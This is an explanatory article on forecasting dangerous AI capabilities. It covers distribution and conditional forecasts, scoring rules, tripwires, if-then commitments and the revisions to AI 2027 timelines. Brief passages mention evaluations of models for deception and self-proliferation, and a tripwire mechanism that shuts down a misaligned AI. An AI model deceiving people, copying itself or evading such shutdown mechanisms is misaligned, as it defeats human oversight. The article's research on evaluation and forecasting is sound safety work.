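# Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities: point estimates, conditional forecasts and tripwire indicators

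## What is being forecast, and why the form of the forecast matters

Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities means estimating when, and with what probability, AI systems will become able to do things that could enable severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Governments and AI developers want these estimates because defences take time to build. A developer has to stop users from coaxing dangerous help out of a model, and stop thieves from copying its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky warned that the first problem was unsolved and that nobody could guarantee a solution by any given date. Laws take even longer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that major legislation typically takes years, while the best AI systems improve noticeably from month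 to month.

Forecasters disagree widely about when advanced AI will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose middle estimate for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, as well as leaders of AI laboratories who expected human-level AI within one to four years. By November 2026, some people were warning of disaster within months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, who saw "a reasonable chance" of a mass-casualty disaster or an overthrow of the government within six months. The magazine called his view an outlier, even among people who worry about these risks professionally.

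Somebody has to decide what to build, and when, before the evidence is conclusive. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" because policymakers may lock in ineffective measures if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait for proof.

### Dangerous capabilities and the tests for them

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could enable severe harm. Developers' safety policies mostly concentrate on a few such capabilities, and some describe them quite concretely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes sample thresholds. The threshold for biological weapons is a model that could enable a non-expert to synthesise a viable pandemic agent, or an expert to synthesise a novel biological threat. For cyberattack, one criterion is a tenfold cut in a malicious expert's cost of finding "zero-days" (software flaws unknown to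 the software's maker) or breaking critical infrastructure. The threshold for automated AI research is a model that could replace high-level machine learning researchers or dramatically speed up progress. The harm here is indirect, because an AI system that builds better AI systems could make the other dangers arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare for them.

Developers run capability evaluations to find out whether a model has such a capability or is close to it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes these as measurements on proxy tasks, which stand in for the dangerous one. Some are multiple-choice questions, and others are trials of uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with AI than without it. Testers use proxies because the ideal experiment would mean asking novices to make and release a weapon. The proxies are usually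 easier than the real task, so a model that fails them probably lacks the capability, but one that passes may still lack it. Failure is good evidence only if the testers elicited the model's best performance. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests generally cannot rule out a harmful capability.

A much-quoted measure for automated research is the time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The research nonprofit METR introduced it in March 2025 and explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and times them. It runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against human time. The time horizon is the human time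 at which the curve crosses 50%.

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though people often misread it as how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent also doesn't have even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's and Google's data on internal use that AI handles far shorter tasks in real research work than the benchmark trend implies. That objection applies to any forecast that extrapolates the trend. In May 2026 METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with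 its set of tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

Whatever the measure, a forecast needs a stated target. In one survey, the middle estimate was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues note that the way a survey frames the question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, even when the target stays the same.

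### One belief written three ways

Take an invented forecaster who, at the start of 2027, is thinking about the first AI model able to walk a novice through making a biological weapon. The forecaster's beliefs look like this:

| When the capability arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 25% | 35% |
| 2029 | 20% | 55% |
| 2030 | 10% | 65% |
| 2031 | 10% | 75% |
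| 2032–2036 | 10% | 85% |
| Later, or never | 15% | 100% |

The whole table is a distribution forecast, which spreads probability over all the possible dates. A point forecast reduces it to one date, such as the mode or the median. The mode is the single most likely year, 2028. The median is the year in which the running total of probability passes 50%, which is 2029. An average can't be calculated because "never" has no date. Two people who hold exactly this belief could therefore give different point forecasts, one 2028 and the other 2029.

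Percentiles generalise the median. The 10th percentile, here the end of 2027, is the date by which the forecaster gives the capability a 10% chance of having arrived. The 75th percentile is the end of 2031. This forecast has no 90th percentile because the running total stops at 85%.

If a safeguard takes two years to build and work on it starts immediately, it will be ready at the end of 2028. According to the table, there is a 35% chance that the capability arrives before then, but someone who has heard only "2029" will think the safeguard will be ready in time.

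A conditional forecast is a probability or date that applies only if a stated condition holds. The probability of A if B is true is written P(A given B), or often P(A | B). For example, A could be the capability arriving by the end of 2028, and B could be the earlier milestone that, by the end of 2027, AI help enables most novices to complete a harmless stand-in for the hardest laboratory step. A forecaster might put P(A given B) at 70%, P(A given not B) at 20%, and the probability of B at 30%. The overall probability of A is then 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.35, which matches the table. P(B given A) is a different quantity, the probability that the milestone came first if the capability did arrive by the end of 2028, and here it is 0.21 / 0.35, or 60%.

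The conditional version also shows the people building the safeguard what to watch for. Their chance of being too late doubles to 70% if the milestone arrives, which would be a reason to work faster, and falls to 20% if 2027 ends without it. Sarma and colleagues want more forecasts in this style, including forecasts conditioned on policy choices, because an official who is given only a 20% chance of some event learns little about whether any particular action would change that chance.

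Published forecasts often mix the forms. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecast that an AI able to take over AI research would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. It also put a 35–65% chance on AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028. The forecast thus combines a date, a condition and a range of probabilities for a single deadline, rather than a range of dates. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the forecast in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of the first milestone arriving in 2027 somewhat below even. Whichever forecast is right, Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or falls apart if nothing happens that year.

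### How to score a probability

A forecaster who gave 70% to an event that did not happen was not exactly wrong. Scoring rules assign a number to such forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. The logarithmic score, in its penalty form, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The same forecast scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it does not. Lower is better under both rules.

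Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The table shows the average penalty that a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely should expect for reporting different probabilities. For comparison, the last column uses a rule that is not proper, the plain, unsquared gap.

| Announced probability | Brier | Logarithmic | Plain gap |
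|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% (honest) | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

If the penalty is the plain gap between forecast and outcome, the forecaster does best by claiming certainty. Squaring the gap, as the Brier score does, makes it best to announce one's true belief. For a forecaster who believes the probability is *p* and announces *q*, the expected Brier penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term doesn't depend on *q*, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

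The choice between the two proper scoring rules matters a good deal for rare catastrophes. Suppose one forecaster gives an attack a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and the attack happens. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.98 and 1.00, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. The logarithmic rule therefore separates the forecaster who thought the attack unlikely from the one who almost ruled it out.

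Neither rule is much use for a single event. A forecaster is well calibrated if things given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and checking this requires many forecasts with known outcomes. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of such forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

### Who makes the forecasts

Specialists in AI, biology or computer security know the subject, though many have never had their predictions scored. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on politics and economics. The two groups' forecasts can differ a lot. Bengio and colleagues report a pilot study that asked how likely it was that, in the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. Forecasters' estimates rose to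 18% in scenarios where AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, so the disagreement may have been partly about whether AI would reach that level, and less about what would follow if it did.

AI laboratories also make forecasts. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government to expect AI matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes Anthropic as the only AI company with an official timeline, and is sceptical of the forecast. Laboratories see evidence that outsiders do not, and they have a commercial stake in what people believe about it. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that its progress had roughly doubled in speed, but Anthropic redacted the most important data from the published report, according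 to Mother Jones. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus pool the estimates of anyone who cares to take part, and AI systems now enter forecasting contests alongside people.

### Forecasts, indicators, tripwires and commitments

People confuse these four terms, partly because several of them involve the word "if". The invented forecaster's 35% is a forecast because it is a claim about the world that events can support or contradict.

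An indicator is an observable quantity or event that carries information about a danger nobody can yet observe. The share of novices who complete the stand-in laboratory step with AI help would be one. An indicator is only worth tracking if the result would change someone's beliefs. A question's value of information is how far a forecaster expects its answer to change their belief about another question. In the example, this value is considerable, since the answer would move the forecast from 35% to either 70% or 20%.

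A tripwire is a level of an indicator, fixed in advance, that is meant to trigger a stated response when crossed, such as half of the novices completing the step. Sarma and colleagues suggest a tripwire for reassessing plans, set at the point where AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research. The lead time is the interval between the signal and the danger. If the lead time is shorter than the response takes, the tripwire is useless, even if the measurement is accurate.

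An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated action if a tripwire is crossed. In Karnofsky's version, if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the model's deployment or development is delayed if they are not ready. "If a model can guide a novice through making a weapon, the yearly risk of an attack is 2%" is a conditional forecast, and it can be inaccurate. "If a model can guide a novice through making a weapon, we will not release it until users cannot access that ability" is a commitment, which can be kept or broken, but no scoring rule applies to it.

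The great attraction of the promise is that people can sign it without agreeing on dates. Someone who expects the capability next year expects the protections then too, while someone who thinks it is decades away expects to pay for little more than some testing. But the promise depends on the tests detecting the capability when it arrives, and the doubts raised in the Singapore paper apply in full.

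"Tripwire" has another meaning in AI safety. *Tripwire*, an entry by plex and Dakara on the discussion site LessWrong, defines the term as a mechanism that detects signs of misalignment in an advanced AI (roughly, that it is pursuing aims its makers did not intend) and shuts it down automatically. The tripwires used in forecasting and safety policy do not trigger an automatic shutdown, so people still have to act when one is crossed.

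## Single dates, ranges and full distributions

Anyone building a safeguard needs a target date, however uncertain the forecast. Forecasters usually publish a mode or a median, but neither is normally the best date to plan around, because that also depends on how much worse it is to finish late than early.

### Which date to plan for

Suppose each year of being ready too late causes a loss L, and each year of being ready too early causes a loss E. Being late is harmful because people can misuse the capability before safeguards are in place, while being early uses money and staff to guard against a capability that doesn't exist yet.

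Let F(x) be the probability that the capability has arrived by date x. A planner who intends to be ready at x might consider waiting one more day. With probability F(x) the capability is already there, and the extra day adds to the lateness at a rate of L. With probability 1 − F(x) it isn't, and the extra day saves some needless readiness at a rate of E. Waiting is worthwhile as long as E × (1 − F(x)) is larger than L × F(x). The best date is where the two are equal, which works out as

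F(x) = E / (E + L).

So the planner should be ready by the date at the E/(E + L) percentile of the arrival distribution. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who decides each morning how many papers to buy and loses one amount on each unsold copy and another on each missed sale.

If being late is nine times as bad as being early, then L = 9E and E/(E + L) is 1/10, so a planner should aim for the 10th percentile of the forecast. If the 10th percentile is 2028 and the median is 2031, the target is 2028. At 2031 there is a 50% chance that the capability has already arrived, so moving the date slightly earlier reduces the expected loss from being late by 0.5 × 9E per year moved and raises the expected loss from being early by only 0.5 × E. At 2028 the two amounts are equal (0.1 × 9E and 0.9 × E), so moving the date further gains nothing. The median is the right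 target only if being late and being early are equally bad.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the *AI 2027* scenario, puts a 25% chance on AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. A planner who accepts those figures should aim to be ready by 2034 if being late is as bad as being early, and by 2027 if being late is three times as bad. Alexander can't know which case applies to a given reader, which is a good reason to publish several percentiles. A range such as "2027 to 2050" gives only two, and is hard to use unless the forecaster states how much probability lies inside it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets developers state their estimates as ranges or distributions.

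The rule still works if the capability may never arrive, because it uses only the probability of arrival by a given date. But it assumes that damage builds up steadily. Suppose instead that all the damage, K, happens at once if the capability arrives before the safeguard is ready. Waiting another year then saves E but risks K, so the planner should be ready before the first year in which the chance of arrival, given that the capability hasn't arrived yet, exceeds E/K. For the invented forecaster in the earlier table, that chance is 10% in 2027 and 28% in 2028 (25 of the remaining 90 percentage points). If K is five times E, the threshold is 20%, and the safeguard has to be ready by the start of 2028.

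A more awkward problem is that a planner who greatly fears being late has to rely on the early tail of the distribution, where forecasters have the least evidence. If L = 99E, the target is the 1st percentile, and few people can credibly say whether something has a 1% or a 3% chance of happening by next summer.

### The year in "AI 2027"

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the near future. In Alexander's summary in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, coding agents start to speed up AI research substantially in 2027, AI passes human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028.

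When the team began the first draft in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2027. By publication it had moved to 2028, but the team kept the story's dates because 2027 was still his mode, the year he considered most likely. Eli Lifland, a co-author, had a median of 2031. Alexander told readers at the launch to think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning it runs faster than about four-fifths of the possibilities.

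In this kind of forecast, the median is normally later than the mode. The capability can't arrive before today, but it could arrive decades after the most likely date. This gives the distribution a long tail of later dates, which moves the median later but doesn't change the mode.

In late December 2025 the group released a new forecasting model with later dates, and several newspapers wrote that the predicted catastrophe had been postponed. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that autonomous coding was now expected "in the 2030s, rather than 2027", and superintelligence in 2034.

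The AI Futures Project replied in January 2026 with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The group objected that some articles implied the authors had been confident about 2027, which they had never been. Several articles also compared the old mode with the date the new model gives when every input is set to its median, which can differ noticeably from the median of all the model's simulated futures. The Washington Post compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median. Reporters also mistook the default forecast on the group's website for Kokotajlo's, when it used Lifland's inputs. The group accepted part of the blame because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

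The size of the "delay" depends heavily on which numbers are compared. The mode of Kokotajlo's distribution moved by one year, from 2027 to 2028, while the median moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. Subtracting the old mode from the new median gives about three and a half years, but that figure doesn't measure a change in anyone's beliefs.

### How the authors' dates moved

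The group forecasts several milestones, but not every update covers all of them. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI good enough that the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The group defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

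The table gives medians. Most of those up to January 2026 come from the correction, those for April come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and most of the later ones come from posts described below.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
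| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AGI | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | about end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, if no substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 | 2027 |

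The forecast dates moved later through 2025 and earlier through 2026. Lifland attributed part of the 2025 shift to corrections to the group's own model. In April 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo shortened their forecasts, mainly because the time horizons METR measured were growing faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo reduced his assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to four.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a second method because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The simplest version has three inputs, which Kokotajlo set at a current uplift of 2, a doubling every five months of the amount above 1, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The amount above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or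 21 months, so the forecast for an Automated Coder is May 2028.

The inputs are uncertain, though. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from an uplift of 1.2 with the same growth rate gives May 2029. Starting from 2 but shortening the doubling time to 3.5 months, the pace derived from the Anthropic surveys, gives November 2027. Running the calculation thousands of times with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges produces a distribution of dates.

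In August the three authors gave these percentiles for an Automated Coder, after adjusting for whatever they thought the model left out:

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three authors' medians differ by up to 26 months and their 90th percentiles by up to 40 years, but their 10th percentiles differ by only five months. The gap between the medians would have made little difference to a planner with L = 9E, who would have aimed for the first half of 2027 whichever author they believed.

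### The November update and its proviso

The biggest revision followed the METR investigation at Anthropic. METR estimated that, since October 2025, scores on an index of Anthropic's internal tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and a spread of 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its assumptions about test difficulty. METR guessed that around 80% of the current speed-up was due to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate (80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7). The trend in *AI 2027* would not reach that pace until about April 2027, five months later.

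Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model-based distribution, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. If the 1.7 is right, the logarithmic penalty for that forecast is more than 3.2, compared with 0.69 for a 50% forecast. Because they had full distributions, the group could see that their model was wrong a year before any of their median dates, which they couldn't have done with only a single date such as "November 2027". But the 1.7 is uncertain because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence about AI's share of the speed-up, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement of that share.

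The new dates came from several methods. In one, the authors kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, and found a median of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. A straight-line extrapolation of "research taste", the ability to pick promising ideas and experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating employees' own reports of their productivity gave mid-2028. From all of this, the authors settled on the forecast quoted earlier, that this AI will probably arrive in 2027.

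Their forecasts are conditional on nobody substantially and deliberately slowing development. The August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) admits that this was previously unclear. Their documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but some of them were assuming there would be none. From August onwards, the forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Some of the movement between the early and late rows of the table may therefore come from this change in what is being forecast.

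How much the proviso matters depends on the slowdown. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026), two members of the group, roughly estimated that capping the share of computing power spent on improving AI at 15% from January 2027 would delay the takeoff by a year. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to estimate the effect of making companies wait before using a new AI model for research. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted delayed it by 37 days. A planner who expects only measures like the 14-day wait can use the November dates almost unchanged.

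### Broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in March 2026 that debating short versus long timelines is a mistake, and that people should hold "broad" ones. Well-informed people disagree by decades, so anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that nearly all the others are wrong. Many of those others are also much less certain than their reputations suggest.

Ord's main example was a forecast by Kokotajlo, then the best-known advocate of short timelines, of when AI will match top experts. The mode is 2028, but the chance of arrival by then is only 27%. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. The forecast gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later than that. Ord thinks a policymaker who finally understood such a forecast would sum it up as having no idea when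 it will happen. That summary understates how informative the forecast is, as Ord admits, but "four years" is worse, because almost everyone will hear "between three and five". Ord's own forecast, for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress, has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three years to a hundred.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analyses forecasts from a panel of experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). It splits the variation in those forecasts into the uncertainty that each expert expressed and the disagreement between experts, and each made up roughly half. The panel's median alone shows neither, and a single expert's distribution leaves out the disagreement.

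Ord thinks a broad distribution calls for hedging against early arrival without giving up on slow projects. For example, a book takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord sees a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within that time, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only 20%. Ord thinks governments and universities should hedge more against short timelines, but that people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging and started betting on them.

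One respondent accepted the broad distribution but rejected that conclusion, arguing that most people should still concentrate on short timelines because work aimed at them has more leverage. Less will have changed by the time the work matters, so it is easier to target, and early arrival is also more dangerous. Work done for short timelines tends to remain useful if AI comes late, more so than work done for long timelines does if AI comes early.

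Ord puts 20% of the probability on the next five years and 80% on later dates. For him, an hour of work that helps only in the early case is the better choice only if it does more than four times as much good as an hour that helps only in the later case. The respondent put a 50% chance on the full automation of AI research within five years. That is an earlier milestone than Ord's, but if it is the one that matters, any advantage in good done per hour is enough to favour early-case work. Both sides are guessing at the size of that advantage. The November evidence favours the respondent because it moved probability towards earlier dates in almost everyone's distribution, but it didn't make those distributions narrow. Zvi Mowshowitz took the evidence seriously and would still be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028, even if nobody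 slows down.

### How dated forecasts have fared

In March 2024, Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which included an early attempt to forecast performance on tests of dangerous capabilities. Mary Phuong and colleagues tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (roughly, whether a model could set up copies of itself and acquire resources) and reasoning about themselves. They found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities. They also commissioned professional forecasters to predict when a model would first score highly on the tests, and the median dates ranged from 2025 to 2029.

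By December 2026 the earliest of those medians have passed and the latest are still years away. Missing a median date doesn't by itself show that a forecast was bad, since half of the events should happen after their median dates. Scoring all the forecasts would require someone to keep running the 2024 tests on new models, but developers tend to retire tests that have become too easy.

More forecasts have resolved from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held between June and October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and specialists. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters the most. Language models scored well above expectations on MATH (competition problems),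 MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts), according to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. These benchmarks test general ability rather than danger, but biology specialists also expected slower progress on a virology test than occurred.

People did better over a single year. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected predictions from 421 respondents around the turn of 2025. Five questions were about benchmarks, four about the risk categories in OpenAI's safety policy, one about AI companies' revenue and one about how much the public worried about AI. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention. Ajeya Cotra's entry, which she described in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence,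 was too high on benchmarks and, like the combined forecast, too low on revenue.

The survey is weak evidence that forecasters have improved since 2022, because forecasting one year ahead is much easier than forecasting three, and people who volunteer for an online survey about AI probably follow the field closely. The four risk-category questions also resolved on OpenAI's own classification of its models, so respondents had to predict the company's judgement as well as a capability.

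A drawback of forecasts with a single deadline is that their scores don't depend on when before the deadline the event happens. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert on FRI's current panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. That forecast would get a Brier score of 0.16 whether the solution came in 2026 or 2039. If forecasters instead spread their 60% over the individual years, their timing would be tested too, and those who put most of it on the 2030s would lose points if the solution came earlier.

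The panel's median forecasts for AI research have been conservative, but individual forecasts have varied widely. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports low medians for a very hard set of programming problems, while the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected the best systems to solve at least 60% of them by 2030. FRI has since begun asking the panel old questions again, starting with AGI timelines in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), so earlier and later medians can be compared.

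People disagree about how to interpret the track record of *AI 2027*. In April 2026 its authors estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August at 70–90%, depending on which measures they counted and how they combined them. A critic quoted in Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The speed-up of research, which drives the scenario, was only 17% of the predicted level. The authors attributed that shortfall partly to having started from too high an estimate. They also conceded that the scenario's mid-2026 chapter, in which China consolidates its AI projects, looked wrong. In November, however, they calculated that the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario.

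Much of the confusion comes from differences in what people measure. METR's figure describes test scores inside Anthropic. Naam looks at the length of real research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate. He finds that this length grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's trend implied. Both could be accurate, but only METR's figure supports a date in 2027.

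### When one date is enough

A work plan should give a single date. Once the planner has used the distribution and a ratio of L to E to choose that date, an engineer needs to know only that the safeguard is due in, say, March 2028. The plan should also state which percentile the date represents. Otherwise somebody will later mistake a deliberately cautious 10th percentile for the expected date of arrival, and call it a false alarm when the capability hasn't arrived by then.

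Quoting a median also does little harm for a near-term, well-measured result, such as a benchmark score expected in a few months, if the plausible dates are too close together to affect any decision.

A scenario also needs definite dates, because a story in which everything happens "between 2027 and 2050" can't be checked against events. Kokotajlo uses *AI 2027* as a concrete path, checking whether the world is roughly following it and then lengthening or shortening the remaining timeline to match. The mode is a reasonable choice for the dates in such a path.

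Putting a single year in the title, as AI 2027 does, is risky. Ord expects that if 2027 passes quietly, many people will dismiss its authors, and perhaps everyone else who worries about AI, despite all the caveats in the text. The argument for naming the year is that the public ought to hear about a grave danger that could come much sooner than they think, even if the chance is below 50%. Giving the probability along with the year addresses both concerns. For a general audience, Ord suggests saying that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040, which gives two points of the distribution in one sentence.

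## How a conditional forecast is written, combined and scored

The date when a capability is expected gives no indication of how much harm would follow, or of what could bring the date forward or push it back. Conditional forecasts can cover both. The ones about dangerous capabilities come in three main kinds:

- Harm, given a capability. An invented example is "If a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the yearly risk of a mass-casualty attack is 2%." An official can use this to decide how much protection is worth paying for, before anyone knows when the model will exist.
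- The date of a capability, given inputs or a policy. Larsen and Dean's estimate of how long a cap on computing power would delay the takeoff helps people choose between policies.
- A capability, given a precursor. The earlier forecast that rises from 35% to 70% if novices can complete the stand-in laboratory step is of this kind.

### Making the claim checkable

The forecast "If AI gets good at biology, attacks will become much more likely" can't be scored, because people couldn't agree on which day AI became good at biology or how many attacks count as "much more likely". In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) wants conditional forecasts to be as precise as contracts on the betting sites Polymarket and Kalshi, so that regulators can act on them.

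Abaluck's worked example concerns GPT-7, a future OpenAI model. The condition is that OpenAI releases it for general use before June 1, 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards, such as screening customers who ask high-risk biology questions. The outcome is that an AI-assisted biological incident anywhere in the world kills at least a million people by June 1, 2029, and access to GPT-7 is a substantial cause.

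The fixed end date is a small flaw. The forecast would cover 17 months of risk if OpenAI released the model on January 1, 2028, but only 12 if it waited until the end of May. The causal requirement is a bigger problem because investigators may never find out what help the attackers had. A question that includes this requirement needs to name a body to decide whether it was met, and to say what happens if that body can't decide.

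The vague claim about biology could be rewritten like this:

| What to fix | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| Condition | By the end of 2027, a government testing institute reports that a publicly available model can guide most novices through every stage of a harmless stand-in for making a biological weapon |
| Outcome | A deliberate release of a biological agent kills at least 1,000 people |
| Horizon | January 1 to December 31, 2028 |
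| Scope | Anywhere in the world, whether or not the attackers used AI |
| Held constant | The model stays available with the safeguards it had on January 1, 2028, and no government restricts access to it; otherwise the forecast is void |

The forecaster can now assign the claim a 2% probability, and assign 0.2% to the same outcome in the same year if no institute reports such a model. Because every attack counts, no one has to prove what the attackers used.

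Different kinds of forecast need different things held constant. A forecast of harm mainly needs constant safeguards. A forecast of a capability given a precursor needs a constant test, since an easier version would make the milestone less informative. A forecast of a date needs constant policy and spending, but published forecasts often specify these loosely. For example, the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 assumes no "substantial" deliberate slowdown. A six-month pause presumably counts as substantial, but readers could reasonably disagree about whether a 60-day waiting period does, and therefore about whether the forecast had been tested.

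### Adding up the cases

Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the condition in the table will be met. The total risk for 2028 is worked out in the same way as the 35% in the earlier example:

P(attack) = P(attack given capability) × P(capability) + P(attack given no capability) × P(no capability)

= 0.02 × 0.3 + 0.002 × 0.7 = 0.0074, or 0.74%.

This is the law of total probability. If the institute then reports that a model has the capability, the forecaster will raise their estimate to 2%. That nearly triples the estimate, but the forecaster has changed their mind only about whether the capability exists. If the forecaster says 5% instead, something else has changed, such as their view of how many people would want to attack. Outsiders can tell these cases apart only if the forecaster published the 2% figure beforehand.

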